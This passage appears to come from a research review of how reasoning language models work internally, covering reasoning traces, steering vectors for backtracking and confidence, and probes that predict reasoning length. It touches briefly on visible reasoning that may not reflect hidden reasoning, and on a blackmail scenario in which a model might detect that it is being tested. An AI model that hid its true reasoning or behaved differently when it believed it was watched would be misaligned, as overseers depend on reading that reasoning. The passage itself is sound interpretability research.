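That line was the start of the visible reply. All four closed models reason in a hidden channel before they reply, so each could have counted three chairs in the picture and settled on an answer before it wrote the false sentence. An open model could not do this, because its trace already began with the false sentence. The closed models also received the sentence as part of a user's instruction, so they could write it as instructed and then correct it.

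This also affects the finding that the closed models' reasoning matched their answers. Zhao and colleagues compared the visible "thinking" with the final answer, but both came after the hidden reasoning. If the hidden reasoning had already settled the answer, the model should easily be able to produce an explanation that agrees with it. Zhao and colleagues call their measure one of consistency, which need not show what caused the answer.

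Zhao and colleagues left the closed models' empty responses and refusals out of the accuracy figures. If the false start caused some of these failures, leaving them out would make the closed models look more robust than they were.

The false captions allow a fairer comparison because both groups of models received them in the prompt. The closed models were less affected by these captions too, so they probably are more robust. The cause is harder to establish because the open models had around 7 billion parameters, while the closed ones were their developers' leading reasoning models or close to it. Size and general ability could explain the difference as much as training method.

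The test may not be repeatable on current Claude models. Anthropic warns that several of them, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

### Handing back part of a trace

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from each additional part of a trace. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. All five are open-weight, and the researchers note that closed models may reason differently.

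Their method, *trajectory probing*, is a form of forced answering. The researchers took a complete trace on a multiple-choice question and cut it after 10% of its tokens, then 20%, and so on. They put each partial trace back into the reasoning channel, closed the channel and read the probability of each answer letter. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions from many fields.

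Accuracy rose as the models received more of the trace. On GPQA Diamond, the five models scored between 31% and 42% with no reasoning and between 49% and 73% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. But between 7% and 11% of the GPQA answers were right with no reasoning and wrong with the full trace.

The increase could have come from the extra length or from the style of the text, so Ballon and colleagues ran three controls:

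| What the model received in place of its own full trace | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The original trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on the information the trace contains about the question. The shuffled traces may have helped because some words, such as the name of a relevant concept, can suggest the answer even out of order.

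Ballon and colleagues also gave a weaker model's partial trace to a stronger model, using only cases in which the weaker one would have answered wrongly at that point. They define two rates:

Rescue = P(the stronger model is right | the weaker model is wrong)

Anchoring = P(the stronger model gives the same wrong answer | the weaker model is wrong)

The two need not add up to one, because the stronger model can choose a different wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, the rates varied between pairs of models as follows:

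| Share of the weaker model's trace supplied | What the stronger model does | Rescue | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Answers at once | 21–34% | 28–51% |
| 20% | Goes on reasoning first | 43–68% | 15–33% |
| 80% | Answers at once | 16–25% | 50–66% |
| 80% | Goes on reasoning first | 26–50% | 30–57% |

Stronger models recovered far more often when they could continue reasoning, and less often when they received more of the faulty trace. Part of that decline may come from the choice of questions. A question the weaker model still gets wrong after 80% of its trace is probably harder than one it gets wrong after 20%, so the stronger model would do worse on it anyway. The recovery rate alone can't establish Ballon and colleagues' inference that wrong traces contain information a stronger model can use, because the stronger model might have solved the same questions from scratch.

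The original trajectory probing experiment can't be run on a closed model, because closed models don't accept partial traces in their reasoning channel. A researcher could instead paste the partial traces into the user's message. The model would then reason before answering, so the fair comparison is with the original results in which the stronger model continues reasoning. The traces would also have to come from another model, since the closed model's own traces are hidden.

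### What pasted text can test

If a closed model handles supplied reasoning as the open ones do, its accuracy should rise with the share of a sound trace in the prompt, and traces from other questions should help little or not at all. A larger share of a faulty trace should produce more copied errors. An error near the start should do more harm than one near the end, as von Recum and colleagues found when they altered open models' traces. These predictions for closed models are inferences from the open-model results, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ballon and colleagues tested them.

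Researchers can also paste text into the prompt to compare the effects of different kinds of sentence. On a problem that a closed model solves about half the time, they could add a plan in one condition, a correct calculation in another and an irrelevant sentence of the same length in a third. *Thought Anchors* found that plans had more counterfactual importance than calculations, so the plan might help more. That result would be only weak evidence that the finding applies to the closed model, because a model that does arithmetic reliably would gain more from a good plan even if it organised its own reasoning quite differently.

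These tests need many runs. At an accuracy near 50%, 100 runs per condition give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between conditions, which is enough to detect a large turning point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point effect, the size Macar and colleagues found for one sentence about a job applicant, a test would need roughly 700 runs per condition.

Pasting text into a closed model's prompt cannot reproduce several measures from the open-model studies. Measuring counterfactual importance and resilience requires changing the model's own trace, while identifying receiver heads and suppressing attention require access to its internals. Pasting can show that a sentence is enough to change the answer when it comes from outside, but not that the model's own reasoning depends on it. Pasted text is also off-policy. Macar and colleagues found that off-policy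 sentences often have weaker effects, so a sentence that does nothing in the prompt might still matter in the trace.

In the blackmail scenario, for example, a closed model might take a pasted statement about survival as an instruction, or as a sign that someone is testing it. Neither reaction would show how the same words affect the model when it writes them itself.

Researchers could use an open model to check how closely the two kinds of test agree. They could take sentences whose importance they have already measured by resampling, paste them into the prompt, and see whether they rank in the same order. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment, giving open models false information in captions and at the start of the reasoning. After they trained a model on examples of both kinds, it was almost as accurate with false captions as without them, but it improved less when the false statement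 opened its reasoning. They suggest that models treat a caption as background, while training strongly pushes them to continue a line of reasoning already under way. If that is right, a closed model that ignores an error pasted into its prompt could still follow the same error in its own trace.

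## What makes a reasoning model backtrack or express doubt?

In the trace on 66666, the model doubted its first answer of 20 just before it proposed the plan that led to 19. Resampling can show that such doubt affected the answer, but not what inside the model produced the doubt. To find the cause, researchers look for directions in the model's activations that make doubt more or less frequent.

### From labelled sentences to a steering vector

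Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built steering vectors for four behaviours: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and recalling knowledge. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial puzzles and probability. They then collected traces of up to 1,000 tokens from three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the passages in each trace by behaviour.

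To build the backtracking vector, the researchers averaged the activations in passages with that label. They included the token just before each passage, where the model is about to change course. From this they subtracted the average over the whole dataset:

u = (mean activation in backtracking passages) − (mean activation overall)

Whatever the two averages share, such as a response to English text, cancels out. Venhoff and colleagues then rescaled u to the length of the average activation. While the model generated new text, they added u to the activations at one layer to encourage backtracking, or subtracted u to discourage it.

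Suppose an activation had only two entries, averaging (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (2, 1) overall. The difference is (1, 0). Rescaling it to the length of the overall average, √5 or about 2.2, gives (2.2, 0). Adding this vector moves a typical activation from (2, 1) to (4.2, 1), well past the backtracking average of (3, 1). Steering can therefore show that a direction can produce a behaviour even if the model never moves that far along it on its own.

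Each layer gives a different vector, so the researchers estimated how much each one would change the model's next-token probabilities and chose the layer with the largest effect. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 in the largest model. They avoided early layers whose vectors closely resembled the model's representations of particular words.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking or uncertainty vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made it less common. Venhoff and colleagues show the size of these effects only in a chart. The vectors for different behaviours mostly pointed in different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar. Their similarity makes sense if a model often expresses doubt before it changes its approach.

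The method depends on the labels, and a label can mark a place where the model backtracked by chance. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 541 places where keywords such as "wait" or "verify" had flagged reflection in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, and generated ten continuations from just before each one. On average, 16.7% of the continuations reflected again, and the researchers classed 93.3% of the places as unstable. Most of the activations behind a keyword-based vector therefore come from moments when the model was more likely to continue without reflecting. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead of keywords, but they also labelled each trace only once.

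Zhuang and colleagues built a new vector from the stable places and removed content specific to each question. Subtracting this vector cut reflection words from 39.1 to 10.7 per response and raised accuracy on 500 math problems from 60.8% to 78.4%. Some of the gain may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per response, since a shorter trace is more likely to reach an answer within the limit.

### A direction from before reasoning training

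Developers make a reasoning model by further training a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backtracking depends on something the base model already had. The researchers ran the same reasoning traces through R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations. They used activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, because these gave a more effective vector than activations from the backtracking passage itself.

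The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Adding either vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model backtrack much more often, but didn't have this effect on the base model.

The base model must already represent the direction, since the vector came from its own activations. It seems to lack a later step that turns the direction into backtracking. For example, a base model might represent a claim as doubtful because doubtful claims affect what people write next, and reasoning training could then teach it to check such claims. This is a guess, because Ward and colleagues did not establish what the direction represents. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that training connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

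A simpler explanation would be that the vector just raises the score of words such as "Wait". A model scores each token by multiplying its final activation with an output vector for that token, so a steering vector u has a direct effect of roughly

change in the score of "Wait" = w · u

where w is the output vector for "Wait". Ward and colleagues calculated this for the various spellings of "wait" and "but". The vector from layer 10 of the base model had no significant positive effect. Vectors from later layers did raise these scores directly, but they were less effective at inducing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through computations in the layers above it.

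The researchers measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", so those computations might still produce little more than the word "Wait". But the researchers also compared this count with judgements by people and GPT-4o, and found it an acceptable indicator.

The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active across much of the trace, including places where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though much less than adding the direction did. Ward and colleagues suspect that the model combines several signals. They tested only one reasoning model, which was trained on R1's traces, so their result does not show whether reinforcement learning reuses older representations in the same way.

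### Confidence and the decision to stop

A model has an obvious chance to backtrack just after it reaches an answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied these moments in three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen 3 and R1-Distill-Qwen. They used questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with four traces per question. They had a language model mark every *answer proposal*, a sentence that reaches an answer and where the reasoning model could plausibly stop.

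About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the average trace had about eight proposals. In the single-answer traces, models proposed the same answer repeatedly, from an average of 4.7 times in R1-Distill-Qwen to 8.6 times in Olmo. The next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar after 52% to 62% of proposals that were not the last in their trace, compared with less than 2% of final proposals.

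The researchers suspected that a model stops once it is confident enough. To measure confidence, they cut the trace after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gave 7 a probability of 0.5, and 8 and 9 a probability of 0.25 each, its stated confidence would be 7.75.

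The *confidence direction* is the difference between the average activation at 100 proposals with high stated confidence and the average at 100 with low. For comparison, the *commitment direction* is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at proposals where the model carried on. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers where the confidence direction worked best.

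The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting each direction, using the best-performing version for each model and outcome.

| Model | Direction | Change in the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points | Change in stated confidence, on the 0–9 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
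| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Commitment | 81.4 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment direction has little effect on stated confidence. One explanation is that confidence comes earlier in the chain of causes, so lowering it makes the model more likely to write "But", while pushing the model directly towards "But" barely changes its confidence.

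The effect also appeared in whole traces. Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from proposals in the middle of a trace and steered every new token. Adding confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed 4.2 proposals, while subtracting confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens and added 4.8 proposals. They chose steering strengths that kept accuracy close to its original level.

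Steering the models toward confidence removed some useful backtracking. On questions for which Olmo had reached the right answer at some point in its traces, it recovered from wrong proposals in 16% of continuations without steering and 11% with added confidence. Steering from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20% across the three models, but Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering restored most of the lost accuracy but shortened responses by less.

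How much the models rely on this direction without steering is less clear. In Olmo and Qwen, proposals with activations further along the confidence direction were more likely to be final, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In R1-Distill-Qwen, position along the direction did not correlate with stopping, although it tracked the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill-Qwen was trained by imitation. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. High confidence is not the only reason models stop, since they also saw traces end in resignation, with a comment about the time spent and then an answer the model settled for.

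### Features for doubt

Researchers build a steering vector from a behaviour they chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers can then look through the dictionary for features related to doubt.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues used a scoring method to find features in R1-Distill-Llama-8B that are active on words models often use when reasoning. According to AIRI, the Moscow institute where most of them work, they started from words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes these features as associated with uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

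A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models, to show which features they share. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. For each of its 32,768 features, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they set that feature to zero just before the model wrote the word. They kept the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

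Strongly adding the features that promote "wait" often produced only repeated "wait"s. Adding the features that suppress it had more varied effects. On a problem about three primes that add up to 100, some made the model return to its first approach, and others made it repeat that it didn't know. Many features in both groups also exist in the base model, which fits Ward and colleagues' account of how reasoning models reuse what the base model already represents. But features specific to the reasoning model were more common among those that suppress "wait", so training seems to have added new representations too. Troitskii and colleagues warn that the method for sorting features into shared and specific ones is imperfect.

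They also steered four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of each response to 100 mathematics problems. Three of the four features suppressed "wait", yet all four made the responses longer, by a median of 21% to 45%. The number of "wait"s and the length of a trace can therefore change in different directions.

Damaging a model can also make it appear to express doubt. When *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features in a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the model wrote longer, more self-questioning text that contained less information. Given this result and the effect of random noise, an increase in "Wait" is not enough to show that researchers have found a representation of doubt. For the evidence to be convincing, steering in the opposite direction should also make backtracking rarer, as it does with the vectors from Venhoff, Cheng and their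 colleagues.

All of these models are much smaller than the strongest closed ones. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents sparse autoencoders for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues report that this work found backtracking features that researchers can use to steer the model. Goodfire also found that steering R1 required methods that had not been necessary for ordinary language models.

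### Do the directions represent uncertainty or wording?

Traces that contain doubt also contain "wait", "but" and "maybe". A direction that separates doubtful passages from others might therefore respond only to those words.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model to show that sparse autoencoders are especially open to this objection. A common way to train an autoencoder to use few features is to penalise it for each one it uses. In the simplified model, this penalty reduces each component of an activation by a fixed amount and removes any component smaller than that. Suppose the amount is 0.2, the word "wait" always contributes 1.0 along one direction, and the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 directions. Both contributions have the same total strength, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, but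 the autoencoder keeps 0.8 of the contribution from "wait" and none of the other.

Ma and colleagues then tested real features from six models, most of them without special training for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features noticeably more active. For the others, Gemini 3 Pro wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 features tested this way passed as a detector of reasoning.

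Ma and colleagues included the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues among those they tested, and 59% to 77% of the features they chose from it responded to inserted words. This doesn't directly test the features that Galichin and colleagues singled out, which were chosen by a different method. Those features may be at least as open to the objection, since the search for them began with a list of words.

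The second test is very strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature could fail even if it tracked reasoning in most ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features. Their result is a good reason to distrust labels on single features, but it is weaker evidence about steering vectors, which they did not test.

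The confidence direction from Cheng and colleagues is better supported. They recorded the activations at the end of the same added sentence about confidence, so the last few words were identical in the high and low groups. When they converted the direction into words for Olmo, they got "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other. The commitment direction gave "However" and "But".

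They also built a direction from the probability of a backtracking word. This second direction controlled that probability better than the confidence direction did, but had little effect on stated confidence. Position in the trace was another possible confound, because high-confidence proposals tend to come late. A version of the confidence direction that largely removed this difference in position kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

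These controls make it unlikely that the direction merely makes the model write "But", but it could still represent how assured the preceding text sounds. A model that has just read its own hesitant sentences might state low confidence because of their tone. When Cheng and colleagues replaced proposals with more confident or more hesitant sentences, the model's behaviour usually changed less than it did under full-strength steering. However, adding a confident sentence after the proposal made models end their reasoning more often than steering did. Tone therefore has some influence of its own, and separating it from confidence would require traces that sound equally sure but differ in how well the model can support the answer.

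In ordinary traces, wording is hard to separate from uncertainty because the words carry information about whether the model is right and how confident it is. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in traces that ended in a right answer, and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. When the model reported less confidence, words linked to wrong answers were also more probable relative to words linked to right ones. They call these results correlational. Some uses of "wait" also come after the model already strongly favours its answer, so the word need not mark a change of belief.

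### What should appear in a closed model?

In the open models, lower confidence led to more backtracking and longer traces. A closed API hides the backtracking but reports the number of reasoning tokens, and anyone can ask the model how confident it is. If a closed model works the same way, then across repeated runs of one question, it should use more reasoning tokens when its stated confidence is lower. This unpublished prediction is an inference from the results of Cheng and colleagues, and none of the studies above tests it on a closed model.

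The test has to compare runs of the same question, because difficulty produces the same pattern across questions. Suppose that a model always reports a confidence of 9 on an easy question and uses about 500 tokens, and always reports 5 on a hard one and uses about 8,000. Confidence and length are then strongly related across the two questions, even though confidence never varies within either. In general,

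Cov(confidence, tokens) = average covariance within questions + covariance between question averages

Nearly any account of reasoning models predicts a negative second term. Only the first term bears on whether confidence affects the length of a particular run.

A researcher could send one question 200 times at a fixed effort setting, asking each time for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Two hundred runs give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2. The researcher could also use several questions, after subtracting each question's average from its runs.

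The correlation could well be weaker than that. Cheng and colleagues found that a proposal with higher stated confidence was only slightly more likely to be the last in its trace, with a correlation of 0.22 within traces. They also measured confidence during the reasoning, while an outsider gets a rating only at the end. If a model always continues until its confidence reaches 8, short and long runs will both end at about 8, and the correlation will vanish even though confidence determines when the model stops. Long runs in which the model gives up with low confidence would restore some of the correlation. A model may also give almost the same rating every time, and outsiders can't see the digit probabilities that would show finer differences. A missing correlation would therefore be weak evidence against the mechanism.

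A negative correlation could have other explanations. An early mistake may take more work to repair and also leave the model less sure. Or the model may treat the length of its trace as a sign that the question was hard, and so lower its rating.

Measuring confidence before the model does the reasoning being studied would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could collect many first answers to the same question and continue each conversation in two separate copies, one asking the model to rate its confidence and the other asking it to check its answer. Among runs that reached the same first answer with a similar number of tokens, those with lower ratings should use more reasoning tokens on the check. The length of the check could not have influenced the rating, and the model would not see the rating while it checked.

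## Is the length of the reasoning set before it begins?

Cheng and colleagues changed how long a model reasoned by steering its confidence partway through a trace. But the length may be partly determined before the trace starts. A person reading the question about 66666 can guess that it needs less work than a hard olympiad problem, and a model's activations might contain a similar estimate.

### Predicting length from the question

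Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such an estimate in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. For each problem, they recorded the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning, when the model has read the question but written nothing. They then trained a linear probe to predict how many reasoning tokens would follow:

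predicted tokens = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, and training adjusts w and b to fit the observed lengths. The researchers trained the probe on 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest. In the main result, predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.84, which means the probe accounted for about 71% of the variation in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71). The correlation exceeded 0.8 across a range of models.

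Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance, but the correlation alone doesn't show this. A mathematics teacher could also predict which problems will take the model longest, without influencing how long it takes. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether they help set the length.

### A direction from easy to hard

Sheng and colleagues built their steering vector from the difficulty levels. For each level i from 2 to 5, they computed a difference in means:

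rᵢ = (mean activation on level-i questions) − (mean activation on level-1 questions)

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 in the layer where they were most alike. They were longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens those levels needed. Some of the similarity may come from the method. Each vector was computed by subtracting the same level-1 average, so anything peculiar to level-1 questions appears in all four.

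The researchers then averaged the four vectors into one, r, and added a multiple of it to the activations:

h′ = h + λr

They varied λ from −0.2 to 0.2. A λ of 0.2 adds a fifth of the typical difference between harder questions and the easiest ones. This change is small, but they applied it at every layer and every token, so its effects could build up. Negative values shortened the reasoning and positive values usually lengthened it, while the final answer after the trace stayed about the same length.

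The vector appears to work largely through the marker that ends the reasoning. Adding the vector lowered this marker's score and subtracting it raised the score, and both changes were much larger than those for randomly chosen tokens. Sheng and colleagues also changed the score directly by multiplying it by a constant at every step. A factor of 0.8 made most of the models reason for more than 11,000 tokens and get almost every answer wrong. A factor of 2 made the 7-billion-parameter model cut its reasoning short and write 5,795 tokens in its answer instead of 386, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%.

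The researchers infer that planning changes the marker's score, and that the score does not explain the planning. Their test is too crude to establish this because it applies the same factor at every step, whereas steering can change the score by different amounts at different points in the trace.

Moderate steering towards longer reasoning also raised accuracy, mostly on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

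| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.3% | 29.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61.3% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 66.7% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, no model gained more than 0.7 points. The AIME figures come from 30 problems with eight attempts each, so the largest gain is 14 more right answers out of 240. If the researchers picked the best of several steering strengths for each model, some of that gain would be due to chance.

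The vector's effect on reasoning length is also less regular outside mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the 14-billion-parameter model used 6,366 reasoning tokens without steering, 886 with λ at −0.2, and 5,137 with λ at +0.2, so steering in either direction shortened the reasoning.

### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Sheng and colleagues could shorten the reasoning considerably on level-1 MATH problems and on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without reducing accuracy. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the strongest negative steering cut the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation's reasoning from 5,881 tokens to 266, and its accuracy from 56% to 17%. Random guessing would give 25%, so steering this strong probably did more than remove useful steps, and may have left the model unable to give a usable answer.

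In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) collected traces on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and subtracted the average activation in traces under 100 tokens from the average in traces over 1,000. Using this difference to steer models towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three R1 distillations they tested, on the hardest MATH problems and even on the easy GSM8K ones. Steering towards longer reasoning had less consistent effects. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by about ten points and lowered that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about the same amount.

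They then edited the models' weights to prevent overly short reasoning. They picked the 2% of attention heads that pushed activations most strongly towards the short end, and changed the matrix W through which each of these heads writes its output:

W′ = W (I − v vᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and v is a unit vector along the direction for reasoning length. The edit removes the part of the head's output that lies along v. For example, if v is (1, 0), an output of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1).

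The edit changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters. On the hardest MATH problems, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model's shortest 5% of responses rose from 79% to 96%. This comparison may overstate the edit's benefit, because the shortest responses before and after it may answer different questions. Accuracy over all responses rose only from 85.5% to 85.9% on these problems, but from 82% to 89% on GSM8K.

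In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) shortened reasoning traces with little or no loss of accuracy. They took 50 problems and paired each model's own trace with a terse, mostly symbolic solution by GPT-4o. In one pair, the model used 603 tokens to add three polynomials and GPT-4o used 251. They then steered each model with a vector, the average difference between the activations at the ends of the two texts. They limited the vector's strength with a formula that bounds how far it can shift the next-token probabilities.

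| Steering | Model and test | Change in reasoning length | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, λ = −0.1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA Diamond | −39% | −27.5 |
| Sheng and colleagues, λ = −0.2 | QwQ-32B, predicting what code does | −37% | −5.3 |
| Azizi and colleagues | QwQ-32B, MATH500 | −51% | +0.4 |
| Azizi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | −67% | +0.2 |

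Sun and colleagues tested the same Llama model on GSM8K and found that shortening its reasoning made it less accurate. The results probably differ because the two vectors were built from different comparisons. Azizi and colleagues compared two solutions to the same problem, so their vector should mostly capture wordiness and repeated checking. Sun and colleagues compared very long traces with very short ones on different problems, and their short traces may have skipped necessary steps.

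Both vectors come from activations recorded after the model had read a trace. They show that something in the activations can control length during reasoning. Only the vector from Sheng and colleagues comes from activations recorded before the first reasoning token.

### Early activations on other tasks

MATH might be unusually easy to predict. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and three artificial problems. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on the tasks. Their probe was a small nonlinear network, so it could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

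On most tasks, activations from the first few reasoning tokens predicted the total length poorly. The two exceptions were artificial tasks. In Parity, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. In Subsum, it must find the largest sum of any subsequence of a list. In both, the model works through the list item by item, so a longer list means a longer trace, and a probe can predict the trace's length just by detecting the length of the input.

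The third artificial task, Cycle, removes this shortcut. The model gets a list of connections that form either one loop or two, and must say whether a path joins two given points. The length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the points are along the loop, and finding that distance requires tracing the path. Early activations did not reliably predict length on this task. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly look only a short way ahead.

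Their results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Sheng and colleagues. A correlation tends to be higher when a sample mixes very easy and very hard questions, as MATH does. But Xu and colleagues also included a multiple-choice version of MATH and do not list it among the exceptions. Differences in the models, the question format or the probes may explain the remaining discrepancy.

### A plan or recognised difficulty?

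A model might represent how hard a question looks without using that information to set the length of its reasoning. Harder questions would still produce longer traces because they take more steps to solve. A probe would therefore predict length equally well whether or not the model used the information.

Much of what a probe picks up may be even simpler, such as the question's length and vocabulary. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, predicted the length of ordinary answers that language models gave without a separate reasoning trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, guessing one typical length for every question gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A probe at the end of the prompt reduced the error to 42.3 tokens. A simple regression on the question's length and vocabulary achieved half that reduction, with an error of 50.5 tokens.

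Merzouk and colleagues also found that the estimate changes as the model writes. They used a probe to estimate the remaining length at every token in Qwen3-4B, and its estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait". The model's internal estimate may have changed at that moment, or the probe may have learned that this word usually comes before more text.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models recognise a problem's difficulty. They measured how long Qwen3.5-4B reasoned on 497 olympiad problems, then trained probes to predict those lengths from the activations of Qwen and three other models. The probes worked about equally well in all four, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. The other three models could not have been planning Qwen's reasoning, so their activations must have contained information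 about the problems themselves. Surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in the probes' predictions.

Ishraq and colleagues also tested planning more directly than Sheng and colleagues did. They steered Qwen at one layer, only while it was reading the prompt. This raised or lowered the length that the probe predicted from later layers by about 20%, but it did not change the length of Qwen's actual reasoning. The result comes from one model and one steering strength. The researchers also found that the information about difficulty was spread over 20 to 50 dimensions, so steering along a single direction may have missed most of it.

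*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched baselines. On programming problems, difficulty could be read from the end of the prompt about equally well in both groups, so a model doesn't seem to need training in long reasoning to estimate difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that reasoning length follows human ratings of difficulty, but that its probes predict a model's own chance of success better than those ratings do. A model can therefore reason at length on a problem that people find hard but that it is likely to solve.

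These findings make a fixed length target unlikely, but difficulty may still influence when a model stops. Sheng and colleagues built their vector from difficulty levels, and adding it throughout the trace changed the length. The model may keep updating an estimate of how much remains to be done and use it at each step, which would fit both sets of results. Steering that estimate only in the prompt would then have little effect, because the model would soon replace it.

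### The first word of the trace

The same question can produce traces of very different lengths. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) attributed some of this variation to the first reasoning token. They studied three R1 distillations, which nearly always began mathematical reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average.

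A model might begin with "Okay" more often on questions that need more work, so the researchers also forced it to start with each of the four words on every question. The difference in length remained. On one word problem about the age of a boy's sister, the 7-billion-parameter model used 125 reasoning tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay".

The opening word could work by changing the next few sentences, which then lead to a longer or shorter solution. To test this, Liu and colleagues took existing traces, replaced only the first word, and kept the next 199 tokens exactly as they were. The table shows how many tokens the models wrote after that point on GSM8K:

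| Model | Change of first word | Remaining tokens before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
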